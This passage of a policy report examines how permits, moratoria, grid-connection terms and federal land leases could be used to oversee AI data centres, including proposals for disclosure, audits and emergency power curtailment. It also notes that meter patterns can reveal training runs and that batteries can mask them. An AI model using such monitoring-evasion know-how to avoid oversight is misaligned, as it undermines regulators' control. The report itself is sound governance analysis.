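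The Public Service Commission issued a draft scope on 17 September (*New York data center review will examine utility costs*, 2026). Fifty-six legislators then asked for more time for public comment and for hearings across the state (New York State Senate, *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment*, 2026). In November, 24 campaign groups complained that the draft dealt mainly with grid connections and neglected bills, air, water and noise (readMedia, *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!*, 2026).

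The pause ends when the review ends, so a more thorough review can also prolong the pause, which gives people who want fewer data centres a second reason to ask for one. Climate Families NY's *Gov. Hochul*, a call to a rally on 2 December, accuses the governor of hurrying a "shoddy environmental review that would end the moratorium". The bill's pause would instead last a fixed 12 months, but officials would have up to 18 months to finish the environmental report, so permits could resume up to six months before the findings were available.

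The bill had still not reached Governor Hochul by early December, according to Dalban (2026) in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*. Hughes (2026) notes in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* that she often leaves contentious bills until late in the year, and that in 2025 she signed one on assisted dying only in mid-December.

New York's order halted about $10 billion of development, if the headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) is right. At the estimates given earlier, that would pay for about a quarter of a one-gigawatt campus. The state's grid operator had nearly 12 gigawatts of requests in its queue in May, but many of those projects would not have been built even without the order. At least one developer is still pursuing a site in the state. TeraWulf,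 a data centre company that began in bitcoin mining, scheduled an open house for 1 December about its proposed site in Lansing, according to *New York reviews AI data centers* (2026).

The state is using the pause to decide what to ask of developers when permits resume. Under one draft proposal, developers would contribute $1 million per megawatt to the host community, or $100 million for a 100-megawatt site, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting* (2026). In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a site of that size loses the same amount in a little over two months of delay, so most developers would presumably rather pay than wait.

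### Hundreds of local pauses

Elsewhere, most statewide proposals have failed or stalled. Uptime Institute counted seven state moratorium bills that had failed and seven more that were stuck. In August the governor of Texas ordered a pause on grid connections for new data centres, a measure that did not depend on permits.

Towns and counties have been much more active. In early November 2026, more than 300 local moratoria were in force in 45 states, according to a University of Virginia research group whose data Hunter reports. The group recorded 73 new moratoria in June, 66 in July and 57 in August, more than in the first five months of the year combined. It recorded only 28 in September. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites a larger figure from the news site Heatmap of over 530 local laws, which includes permanent bans and other restrictions.

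One year is the most common length for a pause, but at least 25 local governments have extended theirs. Several in California began with 45-day emergency ordinances and then added months or years. The law may help explain why one year is common. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the US Supreme Court decided that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation, but added that a pause of more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

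In most places the purpose is to gain time for writing standards. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, describes most local moratoria as pauses of this kind and not as bans. If a pause lasts M months and the project has not yet vested, the condition for a usable window becomes:

C − V + M > D + E

If a town learns of a data centre three months before the commitment point and needs nine months to write and enforce a noise standard, it will be six months too late. With a one-year moratorium, it would have six months to spare. Some towns, including Oshkosh in Wisconsin and Broken Arrow in Oklahoma, adopted pauses when nobody had proposed a data centre there.

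A one-year pause on zoning may not delay a developer at all if the grid connection is the slowest step and the developer keeps its place in the queue. But Aton argues that varied local rules add time and expense, because a hyperscaler now has to deal with hundreds of local governments.

Many of the pauses expire between December 2026 and the summer of 2027, so councils will soon have to extend them, replace them with permanent rules or start accepting applications. Voters seem to favour strict rules. Hunter reports that in November they approved 33 of the 34 local ballot measures that would restrict data centres and rejected all 13 that would help them. These votes took place where data centres were already controversial, but a Gallup survey in March found that 71 percent of American adults opposed AI data centres in their area.

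### What would end a federal pause

A local moratorium usually ends on a date, and New York's order ends with a review. The federal bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026 would end only after Congress had passed other laws. It would stop the construction of new AI data centres, and upgrades to existing ones, across the country. Before lifting the pause, Congress would have to enact protections in several areas:

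- **Safe products.** The government would review AI products before their release, to keep companies from selling ones that endanger health, privacy, civil rights or humanity's future.
- **Workers.** The economic gains from AI would have to reach workers as well as the owners of technology companies.
- **Host communities.** Data centres could not raise electricity bills or damage the environment, and their builders would have to meet labour standards.

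The bill would also restrict exports of AI hardware to countries without similar protections, which is meant to keep the construction from moving abroad.

This is the only moratorium described here with AI risk among its conditions. Sanders told reporters that a slower pace would give people time to understand the effects of AI, including "existential threats" (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*). The conditions are also very hard to meet. The ban would stay in place indefinitely unless Congress agreed on all these laws, and a Congress able to do that would hardly need a construction ban to make it act. Supporters might answer that a ban would give the industry a reason to stop opposing such laws. Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House committee responsible for energy, has endorsed a federal moratorium, but as of July most congressional Democrats had not.

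### Colossus: the permit that came a year late

xAI's first Memphis site shows what can happen when a company does not wait for a permit. In 2024 it moved into an empty appliance factory, so it already had a building, and took 122 days to turn it into a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips. The local utility could not supply enough power that quickly. xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers and ran its computers on those.

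The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, took the view that portable turbines needed no permit if they stayed in one place for less than a year. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 permanent turbines. That spring the Southern Environmental Law Center, a group of public-interest lawyers, photographed the site from the air and counted 35 turbines, most of them giving off heat. In June the lawyers, acting for the civil rights organisation NAACP, notified xAI that they intended to sue under the Clean Air Act.

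The county approved the 15 turbines on 2 July 2025, about a year after the first ones had started emitting exhaust in a part of Memphis that already had poor air. The permit set emission limits for the 15, and xAI removed other turbines from the site. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency rejected the reading of the law the county had relied on and said that such turbines need permits even if they are portable. The rule may prevent similar cases, but it came after that year of exhaust and after xAI had trained several models at the site.

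The company had placed the power plant for Colossus 2 just across the state line, in Southaven, Mississippi. Regulators there also treated the first turbines as temporary. They approved 41 permanent ones in March 2026, and the NAACP sued over the unpermitted turbines in April.

Fines would not have made it worthwhile for xAI to wait for a permit. The Clean Air Act allows civil penalties of about $124,000 a day for each violation, or $45 million for a year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay would cost a 100-megawatt site about twelve times as much, and Colossus was larger. The maximum penalty would be much higher if a court counted every turbine as a separate violation, but courts seldom impose the maximum. An order to switch off the turbines would have mattered more to xAI than any likely fine. An air regulator who wants developers to wait for permits has to be ready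 to seek such an order within weeks.

### Where refused projects go

Opponents of New York's moratorium warn that the state will lose projects and jobs to other states (Phillips Lytle, 2026). The AI Now Institute, which supports moratoria, acknowledges that a pause in one city or county may push data centres into a neighbouring area with weaker protections, so it recommends statewide or regional moratoria.

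There is good evidence that local opposition ends some projects. Heatmap counted at least 25 data centre projects that American developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as the year before. It is harder to estimate how much computing capacity this prevented, because developers often apply in several places for a single data centre, and a cancellation in one town may only mean that they chose another.

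A project can survive a refusal. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the land for a large data centre called Project Blue, which would have used city water. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city limits, and switched to a design that needs far less water. In December state regulators approved the project's electricity contract, so it could still go ahead without the city's water.

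Singapore is the clearest case of relocation. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of their demand for land and electricity, and resumed in 2022 with small allocations for efficient designs. Meanwhile, developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, which had very few data centres in 2021 and within about three years was one of the largest markets in South-East Asia. Cheap land and power would have attracted some of these developers anyway. But some of the compute ended up in a country where, as American officials later found, Chinese companies could rent chips that they were not allowed to import.

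Relocating within the United States should be even easier than moving to another country. The United States has nearly 39,000 counties, municipalities and townships, so 300 moratoria cover less than 1 percent of them. That percentage understates their effect, because most places lack both the power lines and the land for a large site, and moratoria are probably more common where developers want to build. A developer who moves may also have to start again in another utility's queue. For someone who wants to limit dangerous AI, this delay is most of what a local refusal can achieve, and such delays may or may not add up to slower AI development.

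### Are permits a good way to oversee AI?

The AI Now Institute bases its case for moratoria on the public costs of data centres. A large new data centre can raise electricity bills across a region, so people who have no vote on the site also pay for it. A statewide pause gives officials time to measure such effects and write rules that apply across the state. Earthjustice's *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium* adds that one in four New Yorkers already cannot afford their energy bills.

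Critics object that a general pause also stops well-designed projects. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, told Long and Webb's colleagues that a blanket moratorium would hand AI to China. One state's pause is unlikely to do that if the projects move to Ohio or Texas. His objection is stronger against a national moratorium, which is why the Sanders bill tries to restrict exports. Industry lobbyists seem to agree that New York matters mostly as an example to other states.

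Permits are a good tool for protecting residents. The authority decides before construction starts, holds public hearings and can refuse the permit. Its officials also know the subject, since they deal with noise, exhaust and water every day.

Permits are much less useful against dangerous AI. The University of Virginia group found that most of the reasons councils gave for responding to residents' concerns were about electricity rates, water and costs. New York's bill would require a study of energy, water, land, pollution and electronic waste, but not of what the computers do. A zoning board that refused a site because of the models its tenant might train would probably lose in court, because its ordinance contains no standard for judging them. The board also has nobody who could judge a safety test. A state legislature could give that job to a specialised agency and make the agency's approval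 a condition of the permit, though the companies would surely challenge such a law.

Exempting sites under construction from a pause weakens permits further, because the next models will be trained at those sites. New York's order has no such exemption, but it affects only sites that need a state permit.

Permit applications could be more useful to AI regulators as a source of information, because they arrive months or years before the chips. The AI Now Institute wants states to make developers disclose every company involved in a project, including the final user and the financiers. Local officials often promise to keep these facts secret. According to the institute, 25 of 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre had signed a nondisclosure agreement. If a state banned these agreements and required every application to name the main tenant, a national AI regulator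 could learn who was planning a large training site before the developer had ordered the chips. The local board would not have to judge any AI risk itself.

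## Connecting to the power grid

A developer that loses a zoning vote can look for another town, but it will usually have to ask a utility for power there too. The utility and its regulators can attach conditions at several points over several years. They can also limit the site's power after it opens, when a planning board has little say left.

### From request to first power

Procedures differ between utilities, but a large connection generally has six steps:

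| Step | What happens | Conditions that fit here |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The developer states the place, the peak demand and the date | Naming the tenant, disclosing similar requests elsewhere |
| Deposit | The developer pays for the study and proves that it controls the land | A fee high enough to deter speculation |
| Study | Engineers work out which lines and substations need upgrades | Rules on how the site must behave when the grid is in trouble |
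| Upgrade agreement | Utility and developer agree on cost, date and amount of power | Upfront payment, minimum bills, exit fees, a right to cut the supply |
| Construction | The utility builds the substation and any new lines | Deadlines, with loss of reserved capacity for missing them |
| Energisation | The utility switches on the power, often in blocks | Inspections and tests before each block |

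During the study, engineers add the site to a computer model of the grid and check whether any equipment would overload, even if a major line failed. They also have to plan for what happens if the site suddenly stops drawing power. In July 2024, a fault on a line in Northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to their own backup supply. The grid lost 1,500 megawatts of demand within seconds, and its operators had to reduce generation to keep it stable.

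Connection is often the slowest stage because many developers depend on the same lines. If a project ahead in the queue drops out, engineers may have to repeat their study for the projects behind it. After the study, the utility may have to wait years for transformers or a new transmission line.

The upgrade agreement is the commitment point. After signing it, the utility generally cannot add terms of its own, but regulators can still change the rates and rules for all customers of the same kind.

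Financial conditions can clear many speculative projects out of the queue. In March 2023 AEP Ohio, which serves the data centres around Columbus, stopped accepting new requests from data centres because its lines were running out of capacity. In May 2024 it asked the state regulator to approve a tariff (a published set of prices and terms) for data centres, and the regulator approved one in July 2025. Large new data centres now have to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, whether they use it or not, for up to 12 years. Requests fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Approval took 14 months, and during that time the pause kept developers from signing agreements on the old terms.

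Texas passed a law in 2025 covering sites that use 75 megawatts or more. Developers must disclose whether they have made a similar request to connect elsewhere in the state, but neither Texas nor Ohio asks them what the chips will compute. New sites in Texas must also be ready to have their power cut in an emergency.

### The federal orders of 2026

American states have traditionally decided how electricity users connect to the grid, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to develop reforms for large users. FERC responded on 18 June 2026 with six orders, one for each regional grid operator under its authority, according to Husch Blackwell's *FERC Issues Show Cause Orders to All Six RTOs/ISOs*.

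The operators had 60 days to defend their existing rules or propose changes, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The largest of them, PJM, runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and in Washington, DC. FERC told PJM that its rules did not adequately cover how large users apply, how PJM studies their requests and how those users must operate afterwards. The rules also did too little to keep costs from shifting to other customers, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026). Consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC had failed to settle who pays for network upgrades, according to Howland's *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026).

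The orders did not themselves change any tariff, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, so they had no immediate effect on any window for oversight. A standard application procedure would widen the window by making projects visible earlier and easier to compare. But FERC also wants faster connections, which would move the commitment point earlier. The orders exclude most of Texas, whose grid is largely outside FERC's authority, and much of the South-East, which has no regional operator. Abilene, Colossus 2 and Microsoft's site near Atlanta are all in these areas.

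PJM proposed a plan that would have let it order large users to draw less power if they had no matching new generation. On 9 October FERC rejected most of the plan, including an interim service and rules for customers who bring their own capacity. FERC said the curtailment plan intruded on state powers and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

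The ruling narrowed the window for regional action, because PJM lost a condition that it could have enforced after a site opened. State regulators can still impose a similar condition, but the terms may then differ from state to state. The ruling also suggests that grid operators would have difficulty overseeing AI. If PJM may not single out sites that bring no power plant, it would probably have even more trouble singling out sites that train powerful models, because that distinction has less to do with electricity.

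The Energy Department made a more promising proposal in a filing to FERC, urging PJM to track whether each project "enters into service" or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled" (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). The department wanted this so that the right customers would pay for new power plants. The same record would help an AI regulator, who otherwise has to guess which announced sites developers will build.

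The grid operators filed further proposals on 16 November. PJM proposed studying large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review, while other operators focused on flexible demand, customers' own capacity and clearer costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

PJM's proposal would make the window for setting conditions shorter but more predictable. If developers could sign agreements soon after the one-year review, a state regulator that started when the application arrived and worked as quickly as Ohio's would finish about two months late. It would therefore need to have its conditions ready beforehand. The federal process has also been slow, and thirteen months passed between Wright's request and the November filings.

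### The Act of 3 December

President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on 3 December 2026. Most of the law is about building energy infrastructure faster, and it also changes what data centres pay for the grid.

The Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act (BAAJA) shortens federal environmental reviews and gives FERC more authority to approve major interstate power lines. FERC can process an application while the states are still reviewing it, according to *How Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act Will Deliver Cheaper Energy*, a Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee fact sheet that the bill's co-sponsor Martin Heinrich published in September. The bill also requires grid operators to plan for future demand across regions and to use automated systems to connect new power plants sooner. Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat,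 considers the rules on sharing the cost of lines by far the most important part, according to *BAAJA gives federal regulators 'bigger hammer' to break transmission blocks* (DiGangi, 2026).

In return, large data centres have to cover the costs of their electricity and the grid upgrades they need, and utilities must report sales to data centres separately (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, by the consultants Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), estimates that utilities could collect $55 billion in transmission costs from data centres, $35 billion more than under current policy. Heinrich's office says this would take a decade. The extra money would reduce other customers' transmission charges. States can adopt further protections.

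These payments are unlikely to slow the expansion of AI infrastructure. The additional $35 billion, spread over ten years and the whole country, is less than the $44 billion that Epoch AI estimates one campus with a gigawatt of server power would cost.

Agencies have two years to write the rules, and FERC has the most to do, according to Heatmap's *BAAJA Is Now Law. Here's What Happens Next* (2026). A campus that broke ground the day the bill was signed could reach a full gigawatt before the last rules are due. The delay matters less for transmission charges than for most conditions, because customers pay them year after year. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who also helped write the bill, says both current and future data centres will have to pay, according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). Congress can therefore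 affect existing data centres through electricity prices, though it could hardly reopen thousands of building permits.

Environmental groups that oppose the Act, such as Earthjustice, say it will speed up data centre construction, while some supporters say it will not help data centres at all. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) rejects both extremes.

The Act's effect on oversight is mixed too. A faster connection leaves less time to set conditions for each project. But the campaign group Evergreen Action, which supports the law, argues that developers build their own gas plants because they cannot get power from the grid. If that is true, better power lines would let more sites connect to the grid, which would bring them under the utilities' terms.

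Neither effect will come quickly. A transmission line can take up to 17 years to permit, and a gas pipeline less than three, according to Evergreen Action's *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026). Even if the Act halved the time for transmission lines, a developer could build several campuses, one after another, before a line was approved.

The separate sales reports will make data centres' electricity use easier to track, although a utility's total may not identify individual sites. Another provision of the Act makes it harder for the federal government to withdraw approval from projects that already have a final permit, according to policy analysts cited by ABC News. Most data centres don't need a federal permit, but the pipelines that supply their gas turbines often do.

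### Ireland and Singapore ration access

Ireland and Singapore have both gone further than the United States, because data centres were taking up a large share of their electricity. Their criteria for new sites differ:

| | Ireland | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| How developers apply | Individually, to the grid companies | In competitive rounds run by government agencies |
| Power supply | Generation or storage to match the site's demand | At least half from approved green sources in the second round |
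| Other criteria | 80 percent of annual demand from new Irish renewables after six years | Efficient cooling, benefits for the economy |
| Limit on total capacity | None fixed in advance, but depends on the local grid | 80 megawatts awarded in the first round, at least 200 offered in the second |

Ireland's energy regulator told the grid companies in 2021 to consider whether a site was in a congested area, whether it brought its own generation and whether it could reduce its demand on request. In practice this stopped most new connections around Dublin. The regulator finished the stricter policy in the table in December 2025.

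Consumption meanwhile kept rising because data centres that already had contracts continued to grow. Data centres' share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 5 percent in 2015 to about 22 percent in 2024. Some developers also turned to the gas network to generate their own power, and the government responded by declaring that off-grid data centres powered entirely by fossil fuels were against national policy. It is too early to judge the 2025 rules, since a site that applied under them would still be years from full operation.

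Singapore ended its three-year pause on new data centers in 2022 by opening a first competition for capacity. A year later the government chose four winners: Microsoft, Equinix, the Chinese operator GDS, and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance. The second competition opened in December 2025. All applicants must submit their plans by the same date, and the agencies compare them before granting any capacity. The authorities therefore set both the date when they learn of projects and the deadline for acting on them, so they cannot run out of time as an American town can.

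The agencies also consider what a data centre would do for Singapore's economy, so they have to look at its use as well as its electrical load. A safety criterion would fit into such a competition more easily than into a tariff. But both rounds together offer about 280 megawatts, less than a third of what a one-gigawatt campus would need. A developer planning a very large training run would have to go elsewhere, as many smaller projects already have, including to Johor in Malaysia.

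### Adding AI safety to the connection agreement

American politicians have proposed similar conditions for connection. Representative Paul Tonko's Power for the People Act would create a connection queue for data centres that favours sites with their own power and storage, less pollution and good jobs, according to his office. A bill from Senator Adam Schiff would require users above 50 megawatts to provide flexible demand and new generation before they connect, ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports. Both bills would use scarce grid capacity to pursue other public aims, but neither mentions the safety of AI models.

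A proposal from people concerned about catastrophic AI risks would add safety to such conditions. It has five parts:

- **Disclosure.** With its request, the developer would name the site's owner and main customers, and say whether they planned to train frontier models, run them or do ordinary cloud computing.
- **Verification.** Independent auditors would check these statements, the site's security and its emergency procedures.
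- **Conditional capacity.** A site that passed could get more power, an earlier place in the queue or a more reliable supply.
- **Monitoring.** The operator would report new chips, new types of model, major new customers and additional generators.
- **Emergency curtailment.** The authorities could order the site to reduce its power or shut down if a model there became an immediate danger.

Hydro-Québec, the public utility in Quebec, Canada, already has a separate rate for customers who use at least 50 kilowatts for cryptocurrency computing. If a customer applies for another use and Hydro-Québec finds within five years of connection that they are doing such computing, it can apply different connection charges. A utility can therefore make the purpose of computing part of a contract, although cryptocurrency mining is much easier to define than a dangerous training run.

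Disclosure would probably be the most useful part for an AI regulator because a connection request, like a permit application, usually comes long before the chips arrive. But the developer may not yet know who will use the site, or the customer may change its mind, as OpenAI did over the Abilene expansion. The regulator would therefore need an updated statement when the developer signs the connection agreement, and again before each new block of power is supplied. Developers would also need confidentiality, since a competitor could learn a great deal from a list of planned training sites.

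### On-site generation as a way out

Stricter conditions for connecting to the grid make it more attractive for developers to avoid it. They have proposed about 90 gigawatts of gas plants at data centres, according to figures cited by Evergreen Action. Even a quarter of that, the share of announced demand in general that Uptime Institute expects to materialise, would be enough to power around twenty large campuses.

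Some legislators want to make this easier. The DATA Act would allow fully self-contained power systems. Its House sponsor, Nick Begich, calls such a system a "grid-of-one" in Must Read Alaska's *Begich Introduces Companion Bill to Meet Data Center Energy Demands*, and argues that these systems spare households the cost of new demand. That is a good argument for protecting electricity customers, but anyone trying to oversee AI through utilities would have no utility to set conditions on data centers that use these systems.

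A developer that leaves the grid is still subject to some authorities. Its turbines need air permits and fuel, although xAI's first turbines in Memphis ran for a year without permits. A government could apply the same disclosure rule to large on-site power plants as to grid connections, so that developers could not avoid it by leaving the grid. This would require a statute, because a utility has no authority over a customer it does not serve.

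Generators also weaken emergency curtailment at sites that do use the grid. A data centre often stores enough diesel for a day or two, and one with its own gas turbines can run for much longer. An order to stop would have to cover the generators as well as the grid supply, and somebody would have to check that the operator obeyed.

### Who would judge the model?

A utility has no staff who can judge whether an AI model is dangerous, and it would be a mistake to ask its engineers to learn. Many utilities already wait for a municipal inspector to certify that the wiring is safe before supplying power to a new building. An AI regulator could issue a similar certificate, and the utility would only have to check that the site had one.

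The United States has no AI regulator with the power to issue such certificates. Until it has one, a safety condition in a connection agreement would depend largely on the developer's own statements. Utilities also earn money from new substations and lines, so they have little reason to question a large customer closely. Congress would need to create the certificate and require utilities to honour it, which would also answer most of FERC's objection about state powers.

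In the meantime, the site's electricity meter can provide some evidence of how its chips are being used. Thousands of chips in a training run often start and stop work together, so the site's demand rises and falls in a recognisable pattern. This pattern could contradict an operator's claim to be doing ordinary cloud computing. But it would not show which model was being trained or what that model could do, and batteries can smooth it out.

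### Hospitals and banks on the same site

Cutting power to a data centre could harm people who have nothing to do with the dangerous model. A general cloud site may host hospital records, payment systems and emergency services alongside AI chips, and the operator may not know how all its customers' customers use the site. Officials who fear this harm might wait too long to order the shutdown.

The best time to deal with this is the design stage. A utility or regulator could require the developer to list which loads can stop at once, which can wait and which must keep running, and to put large training clusters on their own circuits. Training can usually stop and resume from a saved copy, but a model that helps doctors during their shift cannot stop without notice. The problem is smaller at sites that serve a single AI company, though that company's customers may include hospitals and banks.

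Operators have shown that they can reduce AI work selectively. In 2025 Google agreed with two American utilities to limit some of its machine-learning work when power was scarce. In a test in Phoenix the same year, software cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25 percent for three hours. Both cases involved planned reductions with the operator's help, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if the operator resisted. A sudden cut to a gigawatt site could disturb the grid much as the Virginia incident did, so the operator should reduce the load in steps except in an extreme emergency.

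### Curtailment after construction

A building permit gives the town almost no influence once the building is finished, but the site needs electricity every day. At Abilene, most of the planned power had not yet been delivered months after the first chips arrived. Where the utility supplies power in blocks, it can ask for new evidence before each one. It can curtail power it already supplies only if the agreement or the law gives it that right.

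Existing rights to curtail power mostly cover unpaid bills, unsafe equipment and power shortages. A utility that cut off a paying customer because of reports about an AI model would probably face a lawsuit. A right to curtail power in an AI emergency would have to specify which official can give the order, what evidence is needed and what compensation is due for a false alarm. Developers are most likely to accept such terms before they sign the upgrade agreement, while they are still waiting for power. A legislature could impose the terms later on sites that are already running, but those sites would need time to separate their circuits and test the shutdown.

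## Faster approval in exchange for conditions

A government can offer a developer land, faster permits or an earlier grid connection if the developer accepts duties it would otherwise resist, such as letting outsiders test its models, protecting the models from theft or reporting who paid for the site. This kind of bargain suits a country like the United States, where no AI regulator has the power to impose such duties.

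### What a month is worth

A study from November 2026 puts a price on the computing that a developer loses while a site waits for power. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, multiply the number of chips (N) by the hourly price of renting one (p) and the number of hours they stand idle (H):

Value of lost compute = N × p × H

They set p at $2.40, the rental price of an H100. They consider this a minimum, because a company that gets less than $2.40 an hour from using a chip itself would do better to rent it out. A month has about 730 hours, so the loss for 100,000 chips, which need a power supply of about 131 megawatts, is:

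100,000 × $2.40 × 730 = about $175 million a month

They also tested prices from $1 to $4, which would give between $73 million and $292 million.

These figures are probably more than most developers would pay to save a month. The formula assumes the chips could be earning money elsewhere, but a developer that hasn't bought its chips yet loses much less from a delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues treat the revenue as postponed, and in their model the developer also pays for the chips later. They estimate that a 100-megawatt site loses $178 million from a three-month delay and $353 million from a six-month one, or about $59 million a month. For the same power, the formula gives about $134 million a month. The lower figure seems a better guide for an ordinary cloud company, though a company racing to train the next frontier model may value a month more highly.

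A developer gains from the bargain if the time it saves is worth more than the conditions cost. If the loss from delay grows in proportion to a campus's size, opening a one-gigawatt campus six months early is worth about $3.5 billion. The developer could spend several hundred million dollars on security and still gain far more than it spent. Conditions that delay the opening are more expensive, since tests that held it up by a month would cost the developer about $590 million. Inspectors should therefore do as much of their work as possible during construction.

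Countries where projects are slow can offer developers the largest time savings in return for conditions. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a project takes about 42 months from approval to first operation in Germany, 40 in South Korea and 34 in the United Kingdom, compared with 24 in the United States. If India saved a year, it would rise from fifth to second in their ranking of ten countries by the value of a data centre there. But a government that offers faster approval in return for conditions also has a reason to keep its ordinary procedure slow.

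### Federal land, with and without conditions

President Biden tried to make this bargain in his last week in office. His order of 14 January 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), told the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each they could lease to AI companies. The aim was to issue all permits by the end of 2025 and have the data centres running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

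The departments were to write a long list of duties into the leases. Companies would have to:

- follow federal standards for protecting the site and the trained models stored there
- sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute on evaluating models developed, run or stored at the site
- buy enough new clean power to match the site's use hour by hour
- report their investors, and keep out any that the departments considered a security risk
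- plan to offer spare computing capacity to start-ups

Applicants also had to describe the frontier training they planned, so officials would have learned about it before construction. The agreement on evaluations provided for joint research into a model's risks, but it did not by itself let the institute stop a company from using a model that did badly.

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, three weeks after the departments' deadline for announcing the winning companies. The replacement order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), offers companies more and requires much less of them. It provides for federal land, shorter environmental reviews and financial support such as loans, grants and tax incentives. A project qualifies if, for example, its sponsor commits at least $500 million or it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, so any large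 AI site is eligible. The new order does not require companies to test models or use clean power, although departments can still put conditions into individual leases.

In the same month, Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) made a developer's case for using federal land. It forecasts that a single training run will need a 5-gigawatt data centre in 2028. This still looks plausible, because if the power of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach 5 gigawatts around mid-2028. Anthropic expected construction to take up to two years, so it concluded that developers needed their permits by 2026.

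Anthropic's main argument for building on federal land is that developers there do not need state or local zoning approval. The project needs a federal environmental review instead, but the federal government can speed that up, for example by studying the general effects of data centres before anyone chooses a site. Anthropic also wants developers to be free to choose their source of power and opposes making households pay for new transmission lines.

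This would save time, and a company that needs a site so urgently might accept many conditions in return. But it would remove the hearing at which residents have the most influence. Anthropic's answer is to choose sites where a data centre would do little harm to the people nearby, which makes the choice of site more important than usual.

### The Energy Department's sites in 2026

The Energy Department named 16 possible sites, with the aim of having the selected ones running by the end of 2027, according to Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* (2026). By the end of August 2026, four of them had gone in different directions:

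| Site | Position |
|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SoftBank and SB Energy plan 10 gigawatts of data centres and as much new generation, mostly gas |
| Paducah, Kentucky | A $100 billion campus planned, with its own gas plants |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | The contractor Amentum chosen in July to negotiate a lease, with 2 gigawatts of on-site power |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | The department turned down the proposals it had asked for |

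The Paducah campus would stand on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant, according to Tamborrino's *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (2026). In *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), the Department of Energy promises about 8,000 construction jobs there but only 600 permanent ones. The department praised two sites at Oak Ridge in October 2025 and then shifted its attention to Ohio and Kentucky, Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge -- for now*.

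Savannah River will probably miss the 2027 target. Even if Amentum had signed a lease at once, an average project would not open before the middle of 2028. The lease is to be phased, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026), so the department could check how the company behaves in one phase before releasing the land for the next.

The Portsmouth commitments that Data Center Frontier describes are about electricity. SB Energy will pay $4.2 billion for transmission lines so that other customers do not have to. Seven companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI, made a similar promise for all their data centres in March 2026 by signing the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" new generation and to cover the full cost of grid upgrades. Companies that want to build quickly will evidently accept expensive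 conditions. The federal government has used this willingness mostly to protect electricity customers, and much less to oversee AI.

### Three proposals for a stricter bargain

The Institute for Progress proposed "special compute zones" in early 2025, while Biden's order was still in force. In each zone, the government would help companies build a cluster of at least 5 gigawatts, about five times the size of the largest sites today. It would speed up permits and lend money for new kinds of power plants. It could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president prioritize orders important to national defence, to have the zones' orders for turbines and transformers filled first.

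In return, companies would have to protect their models against the most capable foreign hackers. The institute argues that companies spend too little on this because one that paid for proper security would fall behind its rivals. If secure companies got their power sooner, they would no longer be at a disadvantage. This is a convincing reason to offer faster approval in exchange for better security. However, the proposal is mainly about theft, and a model that is well protected from thieves can still be dangerous when its owner uses it.

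The institute complained that Biden's order did too little to speed up permits, ruled out ordinary gas plants, and had security rules that were too weak. Trump's order dealt with permits and gas plants, which were also obstacles for developers, but left out the security rules.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, want democracies to cooperate abroad and, at home, to speed up projects that meet certain conditions. A project could move to the front of the grid queue if it used clean energy, paid for new generation or agreed to reduce its demand when power was short. Each government would choose its own criteria. The United Kingdom's AI Growth Zones, one of the models they cite, are meant to bring grid connections forward by up to five years.

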